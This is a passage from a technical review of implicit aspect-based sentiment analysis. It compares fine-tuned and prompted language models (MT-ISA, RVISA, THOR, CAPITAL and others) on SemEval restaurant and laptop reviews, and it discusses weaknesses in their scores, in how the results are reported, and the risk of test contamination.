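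Unlike ABSA-ESA, MT-ISA predicts the polarity from the original sentence and its aspect, with no added opinion word to rely on. The training program learns how much weight to give each of the three tasks:

total loss = Σ *L_k*/σ*_k*² + Σ ln(σ*_k*² + 1)

A larger σ*_k* reduces the influence of task *k*, and the logarithm stops the program from ignoring all the tasks by making every σ very large. GPT-4o-mini also rates its confidence in each answer, so doubtful explanations count less.

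*RVISA* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps both right and wrong explanations from the language model. GPT-3.5 explains each training example in three steps, and a program marks the explanation true if it ends in the right polarity and false otherwise. Flan-T5 learns to write the explanation, judge whether it is true and predict the polarity, with these tasks weighted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For a new review it only predicts the polarity, so the explanations add no computation.

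The RVISA scores in the table come from Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, and the others come from the MT-ISA paper. The gaps are calculated from the overall and implicit accuracies.

| Training of Flan-T5 | Parameters | Restaurant, implicit | Restaurant gap | Laptop, implicit | Laptop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 250 million | 65.17 | 28.5 | 73.71 | 11.4 |
| RVISA | 250 million | 66.67 | 26.2 | 75.43 | 7.9 |
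| MT-ISA | 250 million | 70.41 | 23.4 | 80.57 | 3.2 |
| Labels only | 11 billion | 75.28 | 18.4 | 75.43 | 8.8 |
| RVISA | 11 billion | 82.02 | 12.5 | 88.00 | −1.8 |
| MT-ISA | 11 billion | 84.27 | 11.0 | 88.57 | −3.9 |

With 250 million parameters, MT-ISA scores almost the same as SCAPT, ISAIV and ABSA-ESA, and RVISA scores slightly lower. Explanations help much more in the 11-billion-parameter model, where MT-ISA classifies 24 more implicit restaurant examples and 23 more implicit laptop examples correctly. With either method, the large model is slightly more accurate on implicit laptop examples than on explicit ones, but the differences are within sampling error.

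Neutral examples can't account for all of this. About 115 of the implicit laptop examples are probably neutral, and the large MT-ISA model labels 155 examples correctly in total. Even if it labelled every neutral example correctly, it must also have labelled at least 40 of the other 60 or so correctly. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 20 for SCAPT. The large MT-ISA model must therefore be able to infer many judgements that aren't expressed with opinion words.

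However, inferring a judgement and ignoring a misleading word are separate abilities, and both papers measure accuracy on the ordinary SemEval reviews. Testing the 11-billion-parameter models on RevNon and AddDiff would show whether "definitely good food" still affects their predictions for the price.

In RVISA's error analysis, more than 60% of the remaining errors involved neutral examples. These errors were more common in the implicit subset of the restaurant data and in the explicit subset of the laptop data. That difference may help explain why the gap reversed on laptops but remained above ten points on restaurants.

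## Testing large language models

The classifiers compared so far all learned from the SemEval reviews, where more than two-thirds of the training examples contain an opinion word. A prompted large language model can label the same test examples without that training. If the gap between explicit and implicit examples comes from what classifiers learn from those reviews, it should be much smaller for a prompted model.

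The published accuracies don't support this. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a plain prompt and no examples, and their figures imply a gap of 22.4 points on restaurants and 14.6 on laptops. BERT-SPC, which was trained on the reviews, had gaps of 23.7 and 11.9 points in 2021. Either language models picked up the same shortcut from other text, or something else about the test set causes much of the gap. Most prompting studies tried to close the gap by making the model reason before it answers, and their results help distinguish these explanations.

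### THOR's three questions

Fei and colleagues introduced THOR in 2023. Their example is "The new mobile phone can be just put in my pocket." Asked directly for the polarity towards the phone, a language model answered "neutral", because the sentence only states where the phone fits. THOR asks three questions instead, and each prompt includes the answers to the earlier ones:

1. Which specific aspect of the phone does the sentence possibly mention? The model answers that it is the size or portability. ("Aspect" here means a property of the phone, whereas SemEval's annotators would treat the phone itself as the aspect.)
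2. Based on common sense, what is the implied opinion of that aspect, and why? The model answers that the opinion is good, because the speaker can easily carry the phone.
3. Based on that opinion, what is the polarity towards the phone? The model answers "positive".

By the third question, the prompt contains "good" and "convenient", so the last step is ordinary explicit sentiment classification. The model infers the opinion in the second step, where the question presupposes that there is one. This is a weakness because the question can lead the model to supply an opinion even when a reviewer only mentions a menu and implies none.

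THOR also uses self-consistency, in which the model answers each question several times and the program keeps the answer most attempts agree on. When labelled reviews are available, Fei and colleagues also train the model to predict the correct label from its intermediate answers.

The table gives their F1 scores for the largest models. "Zero-shot" means the model received no labelled reviews, either in training for this task or in the prompt.

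| Model and method | Restaurant, all | Restaurant, implicit | Laptop, all | Laptop, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B), zero-shot, plain prompt | 57.12 | 45.31 | 54.14 | 33.71 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), zero-shot, "let's think step by step" | 56.58 | 47.41 | 55.53 | 35.67 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), zero-shot, THOR | 61.87 | 52.76 | 58.27 | 40.75 |
| GPT-3 (175B), zero-shot, THOR | 81.96 | 76.55 | 76.04 | 73.12 |
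| Flan-T5 (11B), fine-tuned, plain prompt | 84.72 | 75.10 | 82.44 | 78.91 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), fine-tuned, THOR | 87.45 | 79.73 | 85.16 | 82.43 |

Fei and colleagues emphasise that GPT-3 with THOR beats the best earlier zero-shot result by an average of 51 points. The earlier classifier, BERT with SCAPT but no training on the labelled SemEval reviews, is a weak baseline. It scores 30.02 on all the restaurant examples, while always answering "positive" would give a macro-F1 of 26.

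Flan-T5 gives a better estimate of what the three questions add, because the table includes the same model with and without them. The questions raise its zero-shot score on implicit examples by about seven points in each domain, but the 250-million-parameter version gains at most one point. Fei and colleagues conclude that only large models benefit much from THOR. GPT-3's score of 76.55 reflects both a much larger model and a better prompt, and they show the effect of the questions on GPT-3 only in graphs.

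THOR's gains with fine-tuned models have not held up well. In accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues reprint from the MT-ISA paper, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scores 89.29% on all the restaurant examples after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.57% with THOR, a difference of eight correct answers. On the implicit laptop examples, THOR gets two more right than ordinary fine-tuning.

### CAPITAL: weighting chains of reasoning

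Majority voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. In *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a method called CAPITAL to deal with such mistakes. It has four steps:

1. The model writes 20 chains of reasoning about the same example. Each covers the aspect, the implied opinion and the polarity.
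2. A program turns each chain into a vector and groups similar chains, using eight clusters for restaurants and 12 for laptops. It then picks the chain nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. For each of these chains, the program finds training examples where the model made a similar mistake. It shows them to the model and asks it five times to improve the chain and give a polarity.
4. The program weights the answers by the size of each cluster and chooses the label with the highest total.

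The last step uses this formula:

P(label) = Σ (chains in cluster *k* / 20) × (share of cluster *k*'s five answers that give the label), summing over clusters

Suppose the 20 chains fall into three clusters of 12, five and three. After revision, "positive" gets three of the five answers for the largest cluster, one of five for the middle one and all five for the smallest. Its total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.56, so the program answers "positive".

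The weights favour common chains, much as voting does. If the model's first answers are mostly wrong, CAPITAL can recover only if the revision in step 3 changes them. That step uses labelled training data, so CAPITAL is not a zero-shot method. The model may also learn SemEval's labelling habits from the examples, as well as better reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested random examples in place of similar ones and lost only about one point on all the restaurant reviews. They did not test the method without the revision step.

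The justification for CAPITAL is front-door adjustment, a technique for estimating a cause's effect when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. It requires an intermediate step that carries the whole effect and that the hidden factor doesn't influence directly. Here the cause is the prompt, the intermediate step is the chain of reasoning, the outcome is the label, and the hidden factor is the model's internal bias. But the same model writes the chains, so its bias probably influences them too. In the paper's example about backlit keys, the supposed bias appears in the reasoning, which treats a missing feature as a complaint about the keys. CAPITAL may still work as a way of revising and combining answers, but the causal argument doesn't guarantee an unbiased label.

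The next table gives F1 scores on the restaurant data for Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, which Ren and colleagues call LLaMA-3. The model has 253 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3.1. The last column gives the scores on altered versions of all the examples.

| Method | All | Implicit | All, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 77.65 | 55.39 | 68.37 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 85.39 | 63.30 | 74.07 |
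| Step-by-step reasoning with voting | 90.65 | 67.79 | 81.65 |
| THOR | 88.12 | 66.31 | 82.14 |
| CAPITAL | 94.59 | 71.63 | 90.17 |

CAPITAL's first two scores can't both be accuracies. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on each subset, so 71.63% on the implicit subset would limit it to 93.2%. Ren and colleagues don't say which kind of F1 they used, so readers can't calculate a gap from the scores.

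Compared with plain examples, CAPITAL raises the overall score by 16.9 points and the implicit score by 16.2. The method therefore seems to improve classification in general, without a particular benefit for implicit sentiment. It also takes a lot of computation, since the model must generate 60 answers for each restaurant example and 80 for each laptop example.

When the restaurant text is altered, CAPITAL loses 4.4 points and plain examples lose 9.3, which suggests that CAPITAL's answers are more stable. Ren and colleagues describe the edits only as subtle changes that preserve the meaning and add "confounding structures". They don't show an altered sentence or say whether they changed any opinion words, so the test may have nothing to do with opinion words.

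The experiment that removes parts of CAPITAL also has a labelling problem. Its "implicit" column lists 90.17 and 83.56 for the full method, which are its scores on the altered restaurant and laptop reviews. The implicit scores in the main results are 71.63 and 73.68. The column heading is probably wrong, in which case the experiment doesn't show which parts of CAPITAL help with implicit sentiment.

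### Arguing for every polarity

Yang and colleagues (2025) tried making the model argue for different answers before choosing one. In their first method, DRCR, they prompt the model to explain the sentence assuming a randomly chosen polarity, such as positive, and then to explain it again assuming the sentence is not positive. The model then compares the two explanations and picks a polarity. In their second method, TRCR, they prompt it for separate explanations of positive, negative and neutral.

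Using GPT-3.5 without training on labelled reviews, THOR scored an F1 of 71.90 on implicit restaurant examples, DRCR scored 75.68 and TRCR scored 76.82. On laptop examples, they scored 68.81, 72.13 and 73.41. However, the published prompts have the model classify the polarity of the whole sentence and never name the aspect, so the model can't give different answers for the food and the service in "Great food but the service is dreadful".

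Yang and colleagues illustrate both methods with a travel itinerary that includes a "luxury cruise", for which the correct label is neutral. Under DRCR, when told the sentence was positive, the model wrote that "luxury" suggested comfort. When told it was not positive, the model wrote that the cruise had perhaps been disappointing, and its final answer was "negative". Under TRCR, the model justified the negative label by suggesting that the boat might have been overcrowded, although there is nothing about crowds in the itinerary. It also gave a sensible argument for "neutral" and chose that label.

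A fluent explanation is weak evidence for a label, because the model can write one for any label it is given. Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) report a similar problem in irony detection in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o-mini correctly classified a tweet about a basketball trade as not ironic when it answered directly. When asked to reason first, it argued plausibly that "kind of amazing" was ironic and gave the wrong answer.

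Training a model to explain itself doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Justification*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Their reward is:

reward = 0.2 × format score + 0.8 × answer score

The format score rewards the required tags and linking words such as "therefore", and the answer score rewards a correct final label. Neither measures whether the explanation supports the label, although Zhang and colleagues present the reward as a way to align the two. People judged 94% of 50 sampled explanations to be logical and consistent with the text, but an explanation can be both without having influenced the model's answer.

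The model's accuracy on all the restaurant examples is 91.32%, which is about 97 errors. Zhang and colleagues don't separate explicit from implicit examples. Implicit accuracy could be anywhere from about 64%, if all the errors were on implicit examples, to 100%, if none were, so we can infer very little from the overall score about the gap between explicit and implicit accuracy.

A researcher can test whether a model uses its explanation by replacing it with one written for a different polarity and asking for the label again. If the label never changes, the model is probably not using the explanation. If it changes every time, the model is following the explanation without checking it against the review.

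### What the 2026 accuracies show

Nguyen and colleagues give the clearest comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, because they report accuracies and run all their prompts on the same test examples. They prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with no examples, with three examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. They also fine-tuned Gemma-7B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

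The gaps in the table are calculated from their overall and implicit accuracies.

| Model and method | Restaurant, implicit | Restaurant gap | Laptop, implicit | Laptop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 71.16 | 22.4 | 72.00 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 70.79 | 21.1 | 67.43 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 68.91 | 23.6 | 72.00 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | 70.41 | 18.1 | 64.57 | 19.9 |
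| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 67.79 | 18.9 | 57.71 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned on labels | 75.28 | 18.6 | 81.14 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned with explanations | 74.53 | 19.8 | 76.00 | 10.6 |

Prompting the three models to reason step by step did not raise accuracy on implicit sentiment for any of them in either domain, and Gemini gave 12 fewer correct answers in the laptop domain. The prompt was a general instruction rather than THOR's sequence of questions, but the result is evidence against the idea that these models fail on implicit sentiment mainly because they answer too quickly.

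After fine-tuning, Gemma-7B beats GPT-4o on implicit examples, though it is probably a much smaller model. In the laptop data, Gemma gets 142 implicit examples right and GPT-4o gets 126, but GPT-4o leads 401 to 394 on explicit examples. In the restaurant data, Gemma leads on both, by 11 implicit examples and three explicit ones, so its advantage is again larger on implicit examples.

Gemma's advantage over GPT-4o plausibly comes from learning when SemEval's annotators choose "neutral". Probably more than half of the implicit laptop examples are neutral, so a model that learns this convention gains most of its extra correct answers on those examples. The few thousand labelled reviews used to train Gemma are unlikely to have given it more information about laptops than GPT-4o has.

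Other evidence also suggests that large language models struggle with the neutral label. Schmitt and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash had trouble with neutral text and tended to assign it a polarity. *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT and a fine-tuned BERT had nearly the same accuracy on the SemEval restaurant reviews, 83.85% and 83.94%. ChatGPT's macro-F1 was almost five points lower, so it did worse than BERT on at least one of the rarer labels.

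These errors are the opposite of the older classifiers' failure to detect the opinion in "Try the tandoori salmon!" Language models seem more likely to find an opinion in a sentence that the annotators considered neutral. Both kinds of error lower implicit accuracy, so two models can have similar gaps for opposite reasons. Nguyen and colleagues don't publish accuracy by label, so their results don't show how much of GPT-4o's gap comes from finding opinions in neutral sentences.

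Their experiment with explanations fits the same account. GPT-4o wrote an analysis of each training example, covering what is normal for the product, whether the stated fact helps or harms the user, and how to resolve conflicting signs. The fine-tuned model receives this analysis as part of its input, and the published examples show that it receives one for test reviews too. Having GPT-4o's interpretation in the input would explain why the model's accuracy on implicit laptop examples falls towards GPT-4o's, while its accuracy on explicit ones rises from 85.1% to 86.6%, the same as GPT-4o's.

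Nguyen and colleagues conclude that explanations improve performance on restaurant reviews and harm it on laptop reviews. The restaurant gain is only about two more correct answers out of 1,120, and the number of correct answers on implicit examples falls by two. The laptop loss is better supported, but it is also small, at nine implicit examples.

There is some evidence that large language models handle misleading opinion words better than BERT. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a fine-tuned BERT on SemEval-style reviews containing negation or speculation, where an opinion word often doesn't have its usual meaning. On restaurant reviews, ChatGPT's accuracy was 79.66% with negation and 77.01% with speculation, compared with 70.93% and 64.29% for BERT. ChatGPT was also more accurate on both sets of laptop reviews, though it got fewer than half of the speculative ones right. Since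 the two models were almost equal on ordinary reviews, ChatGPT probably relies less on the opinion word alone.

### Differences between prompts

Small changes in a test can matter more than the method under study. Two teams ran THOR with GPT-3.5 on the same split:

| Source of the THOR scores | Restaurant, all | Restaurant, implicit | Laptop, all | Laptop, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 76.76 | 71.90 | 71.43 | 68.81 |
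| Ren and colleagues | 80.15 | 54.33 | 68.91 | 55.17 |

THOR's implicit restaurant scores differ by 17.6 points between Ren and colleagues' run and Yang and colleagues' run. CAPITAL scores 67.64 with GPT-3.5, 13.3 points above THOR in the first run but below THOR in the second. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, prompt wording or kinds of F1. Until someone explains the gap, neither team's improvement over THOR is reliable.

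A weak starting prompt can also exaggerate an improvement. In *Implicit Sentiment Analysis Based on Chain of Thought Prompting*, Duan and Wang (2024) used one prompt to analyse the implied opinion and another to reflect on that analysis, then gave both answers to the model. On implicit restaurant examples, ERNIE-Bot-4, a large commercial model from Baidu, improved from 36.96 with a plain prompt to 66.29 with this method. The plain-prompt score was slightly below that of a Flan-T5 model with 783 million parameters, which suggests a problem with the plain prompt or with how the researchers read the answers.

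The list of allowed answers can also affect a model's score. CAPITAL's prompt offers "conflict" as a fourth label, although Li and colleagues' split contains no conflict examples, so that answer is always wrong. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models chose among five sentiment labels even when the dataset had only three. How researchers convert the extra labels can then change the score.

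Examples in the prompt can improve or worsen a model's classifications. Schmitt and colleagues added a single neutral example to a prompt for German tweets, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's recall on neutral tweets rose from 0.37 to 0.51. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4o one random example of each polarity, and it classified eight fewer implicit-sentiment cases correctly in the laptop data. A better comparison with fine-tuned models would include SemEval's rules for "neutral" in the prompt, with examples of neutral mentions and implied complaints. This would give the model the annotation criteria that fine-tuned models learn from thousands of labels.

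### Exposure to the test data

The SemEval reviews have been public since 2014, so a language model may have been trained on the test examples. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of common-sense tests, describes several degrees of such contamination, from training on descriptions of a benchmark to training on its test data with the labels. A model could have been trained on the labels here too, because Li and colleagues' public repository contains the sentences, their polarities and markings that show which sentiments are implicit.

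Models memorise files of this kind. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) shows ChatGPT reproducing the opening lines of the CoNLL-2003 training data, which people had uploaded to GitHub several times. CoNLL-2003 is a well-known test of recognising names. This doesn't prove that any model has memorised the SemEval labels, but a researcher could test for that in the same way, by asking a model to continue the SemEval files.

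If a model had memorised test labels, its accuracy would tend to rise more on implicit examples than on explicit ones, because it would otherwise get more of the implicit ones wrong. This would make the gap look smaller than it is. GPT-4o made 77 errors on the 267 implicit restaurant examples, which suggests that it isn't simply recalling the answers, though it may remember some of them.

Developers often look for contamination by searching the training data for long sequences of words that also occur in the test. *WinoWhat* reports that OpenAI used 13-word sequences for GPT-3. "Try the tandoori salmon!" has only four words, so it is too short for this search to find. Outside researchers usually can't search the training data, but they can paraphrase the test sentences and check whether accuracy falls, or collect reviews that customers wrote after the model's training ended.

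### Current models

Current frontier models seem to have no published results on this split. The newest commercial models with explicit and implicit scores are the three that Nguyen and colleagues tested, and developers have released several generations since. GPT-4o's 22-point gap therefore does not measure what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

Researchers have tested somewhat newer models on other aspect-level data. *DimABSA* (2026) tests GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 Thinking on new datasets in several languages. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a micro-F1 of only 0.25 for GPT-5.2 on artificial course reviews, and adding examples to the prompt didn't help. But the model had to find both the aspects and their polarities and return them in a strict format. These scores can't be compared with polarity accuracy on the SemEval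 reviews, and they don't separate explicit from implicit opinions.

High scores for "implicit sentiment" in other studies may come from text that states opinions explicitly. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (Weitl-Harms and Hastings, 2026) reports accuracies of up to 94% for language models on product feedback. The people who gave the feedback first chose five adjectives to describe the product, so most of their answers presumably contain opinion words.

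Testing a current model would take little work, since the two SemEval test sets contain only 1,758 examples. The most useful test would run each example twice, once with a plain prompt and once with the annotators' rules for "neutral" added, and report accuracy for each label in each subset. If the rules removed most of the accuracy gap between subsets, labelling conventions would be its main cause. If the gap remained among positive and negative examples, the next step would be to edit the opinion words about other aspects and see whether the model's answers changed.
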